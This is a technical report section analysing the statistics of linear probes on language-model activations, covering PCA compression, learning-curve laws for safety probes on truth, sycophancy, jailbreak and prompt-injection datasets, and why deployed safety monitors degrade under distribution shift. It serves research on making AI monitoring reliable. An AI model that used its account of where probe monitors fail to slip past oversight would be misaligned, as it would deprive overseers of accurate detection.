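When labels are scarce, a researcher can lower p/n by reducing p, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The researcher then fits the probe on each activation's coordinates along the top m of these directions, called its principal components. PCA needs no labels, so it can use far more examples than the probe can.

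Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derive the error of such a probe. They also intend this setup as a model of pretraining, where PCA on N unlabelled examples stands for a network learning its representation and unpenalised regression on n labelled examples stands for probing. Their formulas predict the best m from p, N, n and the structure of the data.

### One strong direction and when PCA can find it

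In their spiked covariance model, activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one. Along a unit vector v, the spike, the variance is ℓ > 1, so

$$\Sigma=I+(\ell-1)\,vv^\top .$$

PCA estimates v by the top eigenvector u of the sample covariance. As p and N grow in proportion, the squared cosine between u and v, called the overlap, converges to

$$(u^\top v)^2\;\to\;\frac{1-\dfrac{p/N}{(\ell-1)^2}}{1+\dfrac{p/N}{\ell-1}}\qquad\text{if }\frac pN<(\ell-1)^2,$$

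and to zero otherwise. With too few examples, the sample's top component therefore carries no information about the true one, although the spike is still there in the population.

When ℓ = 3, the overlap is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5 with as many unlabelled examples as dimensions (p = N), and 0 with four times as many dimensions as examples (p = 4N). At p = N, sampling noise alone spreads the other sample eigenvalues up to 4, and the spike's sample eigenvalue is just above them at 4.5. At p = 4N, the other eigenvalues spread up to 9 and the spike's eigenvalue is also 9, so the spike no longer stands out.

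For activations with 4,096 dimensions, detecting a spike of variance 3 takes more than 1,024 unlabelled examples, and reaching an overlap of 0.9 takes about 29,000. Detecting a spike of variance 1.1 takes more than 409,600 examples.

PCA can detect a direction that is too weak to help an uncompressed probe. At seven dimensions per example, PCA can find a direction whose extra variance is 2.7 times the variance elsewhere, but Li and Sonthalia derived a threshold of 35 times for alignment to help the probe.

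### Missing signal, leaked signal and variance

Njaradi and colleagues split the squared error of the fitted weights into three parts. One is the missing signal, the part of the concept direction β that the probe cannot reach. It includes everything outside the m retained components. When m exceeds n, it also includes some of what lies inside them, because n labels cannot determine m weights.

The leaked signal comes from the imperfect overlap. If u differs from v, the spike lies partly among the retained components and partly among the discarded ones, so the two groups are correlated. The probe's weights on the retained components then also reflect signal that belongs to the discarded ones.

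The variance comes from label noise and from discarded signal that does not leak, which acts as additional noise. It follows the formula for uncorrelated features, with both sources counted as noise and m/n in place of p/n. The double-descent peak therefore moves from n = p to n = m, and a researcher can avoid it by changing m.

The leak makes the weights worse, but it can make the predictions better. Suppose that ℓ = 3, N = p, the concept lies along the spike, labels are plentiful and the probe keeps a single component. The true weight along u is 0.71 times the length of β. The fitted weight is 1.06 times that length, because the coordinate along u also predicts part of the discarded signal. With the larger weight the probe misses 25% of the signal variance, and with the "correct" one it would miss 33%. In general, a single component above the detection threshold misses a share

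$$\frac{p/N}{(\ell-1)^2}$$

of the variance of a concept that lies along the spike.

For m < n the formulas for training and test error combine into something much simpler. Let τ² be the label noise plus the signal variance that the retained components cannot predict. Then

$$\text{training error}=\tau^2\Big(1-\frac mn\Big),\qquad \text{test error}=\frac{\tau^2}{1-m/n}.$$

Dividing the training error by (1 − m/n)² gives the test error. This is generalised cross-validation with m in place of p. It works even when PCA estimates the spike badly, as long as the components come from examples other than the labelled ones. A team with n labels can therefore compare values of m below n without knowing the spike, the concept direction or the noise.

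### How many components to keep

When unlabelled and labelled examples are both few, the probe should keep every component, because PCA cannot locate the spike and discarding components would remove signal more or less at random. When unlabelled data are plentiful but labels are scarce, it should keep very few components, perhaps only one. With plenty of labels, it should again keep nearly all of them, because there are enough labels to estimate even the small weights. Njaradi and colleagues map this pattern for 500 dimensions, a spike of variance 5 and a concept along the spike.

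The table shows the first change in an example with 4,096 dimensions, 2,048 labels, ℓ = 3, a concept along the spike, and label noise whose variance is a quarter of the signal variance. Excess risk is given as a share of the signal variance.

| Unlabelled examples N | One component | All components, no penalty | All components, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
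| 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| 16,384 | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.27 |

A probe on one component beats the unpenalised probe once N exceeds about 2,700. The best m changes abruptly near that N because the error has one minimum at small m and another at large m, separated by the peak at m = n.

The single component needs about 3,700 unlabelled examples to match a tuned ridge probe. Njaradi and colleagues likewise find that a larger ridge penalty narrows the range of sample sizes in which compression is best. Most probing studies already tune a penalty, so compression helps them less than the unpenalised theory suggests.

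The benefit of compression shrinks gradually as labels are added. With more labels (n) than dimensions (p) and unlimited unlabelled data, discarding the weakest components helps as long as the concept's signal variance outside the spike is smaller than the excess risk of least squares on all p dimensions, σ²(p/n)/(1 − p/n), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. If the signal outside the spike also has variance σ², compression stops helping at two labels per dimension.

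Compression helps more when the labels are noisier, the spike is stronger or the concept is more closely aligned with the spike. Alignment matters most. If the concept is perpendicular to the spike, a probe that keeps only the top component learns nothing about it, however much unlabelled data PCA uses. In the model, the labelled data can also have a spike in a different direction from the unlabelled data's spike. Compression helps less as the angle between the two spikes grows.

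Njaradi and colleagues also find that, over a broad range of sample sizes, one more unlabelled example lowers the error more than one more labelled example. The one-component probe is an extreme case, since its error in the limit depends on N and not on n.

### Simulations and autoencoders

The predicted training and test errors closely matched averages over 50 simulations across the whole range of m. The simulations used Gaussian data that satisfy the theory's assumptions, with one spike, 500 dimensions and about 300 examples of each kind.

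Autoencoders are a harder test. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into m numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. A linear one learns the same subspace as PCA if it has enough data. Njaradi and colleagues trained autoencoders on spiked data with 200 dimensions, fitted regressions on the compressed data, and compared the m that gave the lowest test error with the predicted m. They did this for 400 combinations of N and n, with N and n each up to 1,200.

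| Compression | Average gap between predicted and measured best m, as a share of p |
|---|---|
| PCA | 8.1% |
| Linear autoencoder | 8.9% |
| Nonlinear autoencoder | 18.7% |

The gap between the predicted and measured optima for PCA is a useful baseline because the data and method match the theory exactly. Some disagreement is inevitable, since each measured optimum came from only five runs and a grid of 20 values. The predictions are almost as accurate for the linear autoencoder, so they succeed numerically there too. For the nonlinear autoencoder, they miss by an average of 37 dimensions out of 200 and match only the general pattern. With little unlabelled data, the nonlinear autoencoder tended to memorise its training examples by pushing its outputs to near-binary values. The mismatch faded at around three unlabelled examples per dimension.

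The same pattern appeared, with different boundaries, when the variances followed a power law with exponent 0.3 instead of having one spike. That spectrum is very flat. Over 200 directions, the strongest has five times the variance of the weakest. With an exponent of 1.2, the value used earlier to illustrate language-model activations, the ratio is nearly 600.

### Probes on Pythia checkpoints

For language models, Njaradi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models released with many training checkpoints. Their main experiment used ten checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model, from step 2 to step 143,000. They took the 512-dimensional activations from the final layer at the last token. The probes classified the sentiment of sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, using between 100 and 67,349 labels. They computed the PCA components from general text similar to the model's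 training data and tested 14 values of m from 2 to 512.

The best m depended on the number of labels roughly as predicted. At 2,000 labels, accuracy peaked at an intermediate m, and stronger compression worked better for checkpoints that had trained longer. With the largest training sets, accuracy kept rising with m, so compression did not help.

The results at about 100 labels are harder to interpret. Njaradi and colleagues report in the main text that the best m is high again, and suggest that sentiment is poorly aligned with the strongest directions. In the appendix, they describe a peak at intermediate m for small training sets and an unstable optimum at the smallest sizes. Under the theory, weak alignment can produce a high best m, but testing that explanation would require measuring the alignment. An unstable optimum can also look high on average, because the 14 candidate values have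 a mean of 105 even though half of them are 25 or less.

They chose the best m on the same 872 validation sentences they used to report accuracy, and the candidates included m = 512, which keeps everything. Their finding that compression "matches or outperforms" the full activations therefore follows from the selection, and the reported gain is probably too large. At 80% accuracy, sampling error on 872 sentences is about 1.4 percentage points, enough to change which of several similar values of m scores highest.

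Training steps are also a loose substitute for N. In the theory, more unlabelled data gives a better estimate of one fixed spike. In the experiment, PCA used at most 102,400 text sequences, or 200 per dimension. The seven latest checkpoints all had this maximum, so differences among them come from changes in the network, not from a more accurate PCA. These changes also don't go steadily in one direction. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank and eigenvalue decay in larger Pythia models and in OLMo, another model family. It found three successive phases of pretraining in which these measures rose and fell.

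The final-layer variances roughly followed a power law, so these activations have no single spike and no clear division between strong and weak directions. Under a power law with exponent 1.2 and 512 dimensions, the top direction has nearly 800 times the variance of the median one, so PCA finds it easily. It is harder to determine how far down the variance ranking the concept's signal extends, and a model with one spike cannot be used to do this.

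### What corrupted labels do to the best m

A more direct test of the theory changes only the label noise. Njaradi and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the training labels with random ones and left the validation labels unchanged. They used nine language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. For a balanced yes-or-no task, half of the random labels are still right, so replacing 80% makes 40% wrong. Under El Firdoussi and Seddik's rule for strongly penalised probes, that is like keeping 4% of the labels.

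The average best m fell, as the theory predicts. With components from general text, it fell from 211 to 127 in the smaller model and from 424 to 208 in the larger one, which has 1,024 dimensions. With components from the labelled sentences, it fell by 47% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one. The table shows seven of the tasks for the smaller model, with components from general text. Each figure is an average over checkpoints, training-set sizes and random seeds.

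| Task | No random labels | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 432 | 420 | 368 | 306 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 327 | 295 | 245 | 154 |
| STS-B (similarity scores) | 276 | 241 | 200 | 117 |
| RTE (inference, small dataset) | 128 | 117 | 108 | 113 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 35 | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 14 | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| WNLI (pronoun reference) | 12 | 14 | 24 | 37 |

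WNLI shows the opposite of the expected trend. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to its small training set (634 examples) and to a validation set that reuses training sentences with the opposite label.

Chance, rather than the theory, could explain part of the overall pattern. As labels get noisier, the choice of m becomes more random, and a random choice from the candidates used for SST-2 would average 105. That would lower large optima and raise small ones, as happens with SST-2 and WNLI. RTE stays near 105 throughout. MRPC and CoLA are better evidence for the theory because their best m moves further below 105 at 50% random labels, though some of that fall may come from the tie-breaking rule, which selects the smaller m.

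These experiments therefore support the direction of the predicted effects but do not test their size. Njaradi and colleagues used logistic probes and measured accuracy, so their results cannot be compared with the squared-error formula. A numerical test on the same activations would take little compute. One could fit least squares on the top m components, estimate τ² from all 67,349 SST-2 labels, and check whether the error of probes trained on 2,000 labels follows τ²/(1 − m/n).

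## Safety probes trained on 32 to one million labels

Wu and Wei trained probes on 32 to one million labels and measured nearly all of a probe's learning curve. Studies with a few hundred or a few thousand labels cover only part of it. Wu and Wei fitted empirical curves to their results and did not test random-matrix theory, so the comparisons with theory below are this report's inferences from their numbers.

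### Six datasets and two kinds of probe

Each dataset consists of pairs of examples that share all their text except the words that decide the label. In the Truth dataset, for example, one statement gives the right original language of a film and the other gives a wrong one. Publicly available safety datasets were less suitable because word counts alone predicted many of their labels, or because they had too few labels for performance to level off.

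| Dataset | What the label records | Error multiplier when model size doubles | Half-way labels at 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | whether a statement is false | 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Sycophancy | whether the assistant agrees with a false claim | 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Policy violation | whether content breaks the policy clause shown | 0.89 | 2,388 |
| General harm | whether a request is harmful | 0.75 | 112 |
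| Jailbreak | the same, inside text that pushes the model to comply | 0.87 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | the same, inside data that an agent reads | 0.88 | 111 |

(The last two columns are for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 models and come from the fitted laws explained below.)

In the Sycophancy and Jailbreak datasets, the number of labels, n, overstates how much the probe has to learn from, because the examples are not all independent. Sycophancy restates each of 71,708 facts in ten ways, once truly and once falsely, and Jailbreak puts each training pair into two to seven different wrappers.

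The 20 base models come from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3) and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wu and Wei trained two probes on each model.

The last-token probe is the ordinary penalised logistic probe on one layer's activation. Wu and Wei standardised the activations, then chose the penalty from eight values and the layer from five candidates, or eight for Gemma-4.

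The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. Taking the maximum makes it nonlinear, so the formulas for linear probes do not apply to it.

### The size law and the label law

Probe error here is 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. With a million labels, it falls as a power of the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

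$$E_\infty(N)=A\,N^{-c}.$$

For the all-layer probe on Truth, the error falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. The fit gives A = 0.147 and c = 0.216, and no Qwen2.5 model is more than 0.012 from the line. The last-token probe has a higher error on small models, about 0.26 at 0.5B, but does almost as well as the all-layer probe on the largest, at about 0.06. Its exponent is 0.279, and its largest deviation from its fitted line is also 0.012.

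Wu and Wei call $E_\infty$ the floor. With fewer labels, the error lies between chance and the floor:

$$E(N,n)=E_\infty(N)+\frac{\tfrac12-E_\infty(N)}{1+(n/n_{1/2})^g},\qquad n_{1/2}=\frac B{\sqrt N}.$$

The half-way point $n_{1/2}$ is the number of labels at which the error has fallen halfway from chance to the floor. The steepness g controls how gradually the error falls. Wu and Wei fix g at 1 for the all-layer probe. On Truth with Qwen2.5, the resulting curve fits the 70 measurements with a root-mean-square error of 0.030 and a maximum error of 0.115. The last-token probe needs g = 0.61, which gives corresponding errors of 0.025 and 0.092.

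The floor does not seem to come from the last-token probe being linear. When Wu and Wei replaced the probe with a small neural network on the same layer, the AUROC at a million labels fell by 0.001 on average over 13 models. In the theory, the error remaining at the floor would count as label noise.

### How well the laws forecast a larger model

To test the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them on at least the three smallest models of a family and predicted the error for the next larger model. Of the 72 predictions at the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. With a straight line through the two largest models in the fit, 54% of predictions were within 0.02.

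Those predictions use only the size law. Predicting whole learning curves also requires the label law, and 47% of 702 such predictions were within 0.02 of the measured values. The laws were better at predicting which of the two probes would perform better. For Qwen2.5-32B, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and it did at 9,100.

Neighbouring models differ little, so a fair baseline is to predict the same error for the next model as for the last one. This baseline was within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the size law.

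This is a forecast by the third standard, and none of the random-matrix tests so far has produced one for a language model. But it requires probes for the same task on several smaller models, with many labels. Since the labels describe the text, a team that already has them can reuse them on the larger model, so the forecast mainly saves the team from running that model. For a new task, the team would have to collect labels and fit the constants again.

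### From squared error to AUROC

To compare these curves with the theory, one has to convert between error measures. For two Gaussian classes with means ±δ and the same covariance Σ, the earlier AUROC formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt2\,\Theta),\qquad \Theta=\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

With the threshold half-way between the classes, the accuracy is Φ(Θ).

For diagnostic tests, medical statisticians use a version of the same formula that allows the two classes to have different variances. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* cautions that the Gaussian assumption is theoretical and recommends a rank-based estimate for data that aren't Gaussian.

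Dobriban and Wager derived the limit of Θ for ridge classifiers, for any Σ but with δ in a random direction. With uncorrelated features the best penalty is a very strong one, and their formula gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+p/n}}\right),\qquad s=\|\delta\|.$$

With few labels, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 grows as $\sqrt n$, while the squared cosine between w and δ grows as n. The squared cosine determines the share of variance explained, so quadrupling the number of labels quadruples that share but only doubles the AUROC's distance from 0.5. With many labels, the gap to the floor shrinks as 1/n on both measures.

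Accuracy can follow yet another exponent. If a noiseless linear rule assigns the labels and the probe is off by a small angle, the misclassification rate is proportional to the angle, but 1 − AUROC and the excess risk are proportional to its square. An exponent measured for one kind of error therefore does not generally predict the exponent for another.

### Wider models need fewer labels

If p/n alone determined a probe's error, the number of labels needed would grow in proportion to p. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, p grows ninefold, yet the number of labels needed on Truth falls sharply:

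| Model size | p | Half-way labels, last-token probe | p/n at that point | Half-way labels, all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 0.5 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 395 | 3.9 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 127 | 16 | 975 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 36 | 2,132 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 65 | 79 | 846 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 63 | 81 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 546 | 243 |

The value of 15 is an extrapolation, because the smallest training set had 32 labels. For the all-layer probe, Wu and Wei also tried replacing N with the activation width in the label law, across all five families. The number of labels needed fell almost in inverse proportion to the width (exponent −0.93), whereas p/n alone would predict a rise in proportion to the width.

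Accounting for the floors removes part of the conflict. Truth and falsehood are further apart in larger models, which makes the direction between them easier to estimate. If Φ(−√2 s) equals the last-token probe's floor, which is 0.26 for the 0.5B model and 0.06 for the 72B model, the formula for uncorrelated features puts the half-way point at about 1,300 labels for the smaller model and 1,100 for the larger. The formula predicts hardly any change because the greater separation roughly cancels the effect of the greater width.

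This is not far from the measured 1,788 for the 0.5B model, but it is more than 70 times too high for the 72B model. With 32 labels, uncorrelated features would give the 72B model an AUROC of 0.54, while the fitted curve gives about 0.77.

Closer alignment between the class difference and the high-variance directions could explain the rest. If the two classes differ only along the m directions of highest variance, and the activations hardly vary in the others, then m replaces p in the formula. A half-way point at 15 labels corresponds to about 110 such directions out of 8,192. For the 7B model, the half-way point at 99 labels corresponds to about 330 out of 3,584. The figure of 110 is close to the effective dimension, below 100, that Ying and colleagues estimated for another model with 8,192-dimensional activations. For the 0.5B model, the same calculation gives more directions than the model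 has, so the concept may lie partly in low-variance directions, where a probe learns it slowly.

The larger models would then need fewer labels because their strongest directions contain more of the concept. Wei and colleagues found that pretraining has a similar effect on image networks. But nobody has measured the alignment for these probes, and a change in the spectrum could contribute too.

Two comparisons at fixed width support the idea that something other than p matters:

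- Wu and Wei also trained last-token probes on the instruction-tuned versions of the seven Qwen2.5 models, with up to 100,000 labels. Instruction tuning doesn't change p, yet the fitted constant B was 16, compared with 281 for the base models. The half-way point was therefore about 18 times lower.
- The all-layer probe has the same number of weights on every dataset, but its half-way point is about 31 times higher for Truth than for Prompt injection. The texts differ between datasets, so this could reflect the spectrum as well as the alignment.

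The number of weights still matters when comparing the two probes on the same model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer probe has 28 times as many weights as the last-token probe and needs about 22 times as many labels to get halfway. But the all-layer probe also reads more tokens and uses a different training method, so the number of weights may not be the only cause of the difference.

### What the steepness can tell

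At large $n$, the fitted curve for the last-token probe approaches its floor as $n^{-0.61}$, whereas the theory gives $n^{-1}$ for uncorrelated features. The measured curve therefore seems to approach its floor more slowly than the theory predicts for such features, as one would expect if the variances and the concept's signal followed power laws.

The comparison is less clear than it looks, because g describes the whole curve, not only its end. For uncorrelated features, the AUROC first rises as $\sqrt n$, and the remaining gap falls as 1/n only later. Fitting the label law to that theoretical curve, with the 7B model's floor and half-way point and the same ten label counts, gives a steepness of about 0.8. Wu and Wei's values for the last-token probe range from 0.54 to 0.79 across the five families. Most are still below the theoretical value, but the difference is much smaller than the one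 between 0.61 and 1.

Some of the remaining difference may come from fitting one pair of constants, B and g, to all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. If the half-way points do not fall exactly as $1/\sqrt N$, a flatter curve is a compromise between them. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary, the best value for this probe was 0.80 rather than 0.5.

Under power-law theory, 0.61 could also reflect very different alignments, depending on whether the labels are noisy. If it were the exponent of a tuned probe's excess risk, the earlier rates would give b = 1.6 with clean labels and b = 2.6 with noisy ones, where the concept's signal variance falls off across directions with exponent b.

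A learning curve can also change from one rate to the other. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) shows that squared error falls quickly while label noise is negligible, then more slowly once there are enough examples for the noise to matter. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) finds a similar change in misclassification error, including on MNIST digits. A single steepness fitted across 32 to one million labels may therefore average the two stages.

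Wu and Wei fit the floor to the errors at a million labels, so the label law assumes that learning is nearly complete there. If the error were still falling slowly, the fitted floor would also include error that more labels would remove.

### No reported peak near n = p

Wu and Wei mention no rise in error as n approaches p. Their grid includes about 3,162 labels, close to the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, so it would probably have shown a large rise. Measuring AUROC instead of squared error would not hide it, because AUROC falls when the probe's cosine with the concept direction falls, and that cosine halved near the peak in the earlier example without a penalty.

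The theory predicts the lack of a peak for probes with a tuned penalty, but one would expect this even without the theory, so it is only weak evidence for it. The label law could not have shown a peak because its error can only fall as n grows.

### How to turn the data into a test

The datasets are large enough for a proper test by the second standard, in which the formula has to match the measured error with no fitted constants. For Qwen2.5-7B and the Truth dataset, it could go as follows:

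1. Save the activations of one layer for all the training statements and estimate Σ from them. With a million examples and 3,584 dimensions, sampling noise would spread equal eigenvalues by only about 12% in either direction, and more text would reduce this further.
2. Estimate the concept direction and the noise by fitting least squares to a large labelled set. With a million independent labels, errors in the estimated weights would add almost nothing to the prediction error. The direction's components along the eigenvectors of Σ give the alignment.
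3. Use the general error formula to predict the squared error of ridge probes at each smaller n, for penalties chosen in advance. Then convert the prediction to AUROC.
4. Train ridge probes on random subsets of those sizes and compare both measures on new statements.

If the squared error matched its prediction but the AUROC didn't, the problem would be in the Gaussian conversion. If neither matched, the problem would be in the formula's assumptions or in the estimates of Σ and the concept direction.

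Wu and Wei's design would need three changes. First, it would use only one statement from each pair, which would make the examples less dependent on each other and still leave more than 150 examples per dimension. Second, the layer would have to stay fixed, because choosing it separately for each training set mixes learning curves from different activations. Third, the test statements would have to come from the same relations as the training statements. In the original split, the probe trains on some relations, such as birthplaces, and is scored on others, so its error floor includes any error from failing to transfer between relations.

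Training a few probes with almost no penalty on 2,000 to 6,000 labels would show whether the peak appears where the formula predicts. Repeating the calculation for all seven Qwen2.5 models would show whether the measured spectra and alignments explain why the half-way point falls from 1,788 labels to about 15.

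## Probes used on data unlike their training data

The formulas so far assume that a probe's new activations come from the same distribution as its training activations. A safety monitor trained on curated prompts and run on user traffic breaks that assumption. With one extra matrix, the random-matrix formula extends to covariate shift, where the distribution of activations changes but the labelling rule stays fixed. It cannot predict the effect of concept shift, where the labelling rule changes.

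### The error formula with a second covariance

Suppose activations have covariance Σ in training and Σ′ in deployment, while the concept direction β and the label noise stay the same. (If the probe has an intercept, both matrices should measure deviations from the training mean, so Σ′ includes any change in the mean.) The probe's weights $\hat\beta$ depend only on the training data, so the shift doesn't affect their distribution. It changes only how much errors in the weights add to the excess risk, which is now the average of $(\hat\beta-\beta)^\top\Sigma'(\hat\beta-\beta)$.

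In the simplified problem of Cheng and Montanari, the error in the weights is

$$\hat\beta-\beta=-\kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\beta+\sqrt{\frac En}\;\Sigma^{1/2}(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}g,$$

where g is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Inserting this and averaging over g removes the cross term and leaves

$$\text{excess risk}=\kappa^2\,\beta^\top(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\Sigma'(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\beta+\frac En\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Sigma\Sigma'(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-2}\big].$$

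The effective regularisation κ and the total error E are still those of the training distribution. The first term is the signal lost by shrinking the probe's weights, and the second is the noise the probe fitted in training. Both are now weighted by the deployment variance. If Σ′ equals Σ, they sum to E − σ², the excess risk on the training distribution.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves an equivalent formula in the proportional regime, for activations that are a fixed matrix times a vector of independent coordinates. The second term uses only the deployment variance along each principal direction of Σ, so the training and deployment covariances can have different eigenvectors.

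For Gaussian activations with more labels than dimensions and no penalty, the formula has an exact version, which Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, use as their starting point:

$$\text{excess risk}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n-p-1}\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{v_i^\top\Sigma' v_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

Without a shift, every ratio in the sum is 1, so a shift multiplies the excess risk by the average ratio of deployment variance to training variance. One direction can dominate that average. With 3,584 dimensions, the excess risk doubles if one direction becomes 3,584 times as variable and the others stay the same.

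### When low-variance directions start to vary

In the earlier example with two variance levels, κ is 0.290, E is 0.362 and the excess risk is 0.11 at λ = 0.1 for the concept that lies entirely in the high-variance directions. In deployment, the variance of the low-variance directions could rise from 0.1 to 1.

The noise in the low-variance directions now contributes 0.428 to the excess risk instead of 0.043. The missed signal stays at 0.0008, because the concept has no component in those directions, and the noise in the high-variance directions still contributes 0.068. The excess risk therefore rises to 0.50, even though the labelling rule is unchanged. The probe also ranks examples less accurately, with the correlation between its score and the true signal falling from 0.95 to 0.81.

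Noise in the low-variance directions did little harm in training only because the activations hardly varied there. A larger penalty prevents most of the damage in deployment:

| λ | Excess risk, training distribution | Excess risk, deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 (best for training) | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 1.3 (best for deployment) | 0.071 | 0.085 |

λ = 0.1 looks only slightly worse than λ = 0.73 on the training distribution, but its excess risk in deployment is five times as large.

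For the concept in the low-variance directions, the same shift raises the excess risk from 0.91 to 7.1. But it also raises the variance of the concept's signal from 1 to 10, so the share of the signal that the probe misses falls from 91% to 71%. Whether the shift hurts the probe depends on which measure one uses.

A team can estimate the noise term without deployment labels by running the model on deployment text to measure Σ′ and using GCV on the training set to estimate E. In the high-variance example, the noise term is nearly all of the excess risk. The missed-signal term is harder to estimate because it requires β.

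### Which covariate shifts hurt

Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift "hard" if the ratio of deployment variance to training variance is larger for directions that varied less in training, and the total variance does not fall. The shift in the example is hard. For unpenalised least squares with more labels than dimensions, a hard shift never lowers the error. Their result for random features needs further conditions, such as low label noise and equal total variance in training and deployment. Many shifts are neither hard nor easy, because they raise the relative variance of some weak directions and lower that of others.

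They also prove that when an unpenalised model has more random features than examples, its error under the shift is an exact linear function of its error without the shift as the number of features varies. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones, provided that the total variance stays the same. Image classifiers tested on altered versions of ImageNet qualitatively follow the same pattern, with a slope above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images on which human annotators agree. The theorem compares models that differ only in their number of random features, so it doesn't imply that the layer or network with the best probe in training will also have the best one in deployment.

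A shift can also reduce error. In the example, the excess risk would fall from 0.11 to 0.07 if the low-variance directions stopped varying. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived a formula for kernel regression using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. For linear regression, this reduces to the formula above. They used their formula to find which test distributions over 1,000 handwritten eights and nines from MNIST would give the lowest and highest error. For both distributions, the predicted learning curves closely matched those of kernel regressions and trained networks with 2,000 units per layer.

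This result meets the second standard, a numerical match with the population quantities known, under a distribution shift. But the shift was a mild test of the theory. Both distributions covered the same 1,000 images and differed only in how often each image appeared. Every image kept its label, so the labelling rule could not change, and every test image belonged to the set that defined the formula's inputs.

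Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan also looked for the best training distribution for a fixed test distribution. With 30 training images, the best distribution gave more weight to eights and nines near the centre of their class. A distribution that was best for a small training set could be worse than uniform sampling for a larger one.

Their linear example shows why. If some directions never vary in the training data, a probe can't learn how the concept depends on them, and adding labels doesn't remove the resulting error. But with fewer directions to learn, the probe needs fewer labels. In their 120-dimensional example, the concept depended on 60 dimensions, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 labels, training data that varied only in those 40 gave a lower error than more varied data. Narrow training sets for concept probes, such as statements built from one template, have the same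 tradeoff.

### The best penalty under a shift

The best λ moved from 0.73 to 1.3 in the example because the concept was aligned with particular directions. If β has no preferred direction, Patil and colleagues prove that the best λ is σ²(p/n)/r² for any Σ′, where r² is the squared length of β. A λ chosen by GCV on the training data is then also right for deployment. They note that such a β may not be realistic, and they leave open how to tune λ from data in other cases.

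The best penalty can also move down, and even below zero. Patil and colleagues show that this cannot happen under covariate shift when there are more labels than dimensions. When p exceeds n and the training activations vary equally in every direction, the best λ is negative if

$$\beta^\top\Sigma'\beta\;>\;s'\left[r^2+\sigma^2\left(\frac{p/n}{p/n-1}\right)^3\right],$$

where s′ is the average deployment variance over all directions. The left side is the variance of the concept's signal in deployment. With p/n = 2 and noise a quarter of r², that variance must be more than three times s′r², the value for a concept with no preferred direction. Having too few labels already shrinks the weights, and this shrinkage costs more when the concept's own direction becomes more variable. A negative penalty undoes part of it.

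In this regime, the best penalty for finding the concept direction is always positive. The squared error of the weights equals the excess risk under covariate shift with Σ′ = I.

Patil and colleagues saw the best λ change sign on MNIST, in regressions that predicted a digit's value. With no shift, the best λ was 1.03. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the fours from the test set, to 0 when they also removed the threes, and to −0.48 when they also removed the twos. However, removing images by their label also changes the relation between image and label, so this is not pure covariate shift.

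They also prove that if λ minimizes the deployment error, more labels never raise that error in the limit, whatever the shift. The guarantee requires tuning λ on deployment data, which a team may not have when it trains the probe. Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated that, for random-feature models under a hard shift, tuning λ on the training distribution left a peak in the error as the number of features grew, while tuning it on the deployment distribution removed the peak.

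### When the labelling rule changes

Now let the concept direction in deployment be β + d instead of β. By the formula of Patil and colleagues, the excess risk then gains two terms,

$$d^\top\Sigma' d+2\kappa\,\beta^\top(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\Sigma' d .$$

More labels and a smaller penalty drive κ towards zero, which removes the second of these terms but not the first. Nothing in the training data depends on d, and GCV, a random hold-out set and the covariate-shift formula all omit d.

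The rule can change even if the meaning of the label doesn't, because a probe may rely on a correlate of the concept. Suppose the label has variance 1. One coordinate of the activation is the label plus noise of variance 1. Another coordinate, also with variance 1, records the topic of the text and has a correlation of 0.9 with the label in the training set. With unlimited training data, least squares gives these coordinates weights of 0.16 and 0.76, and its mean squared error is 0.16.

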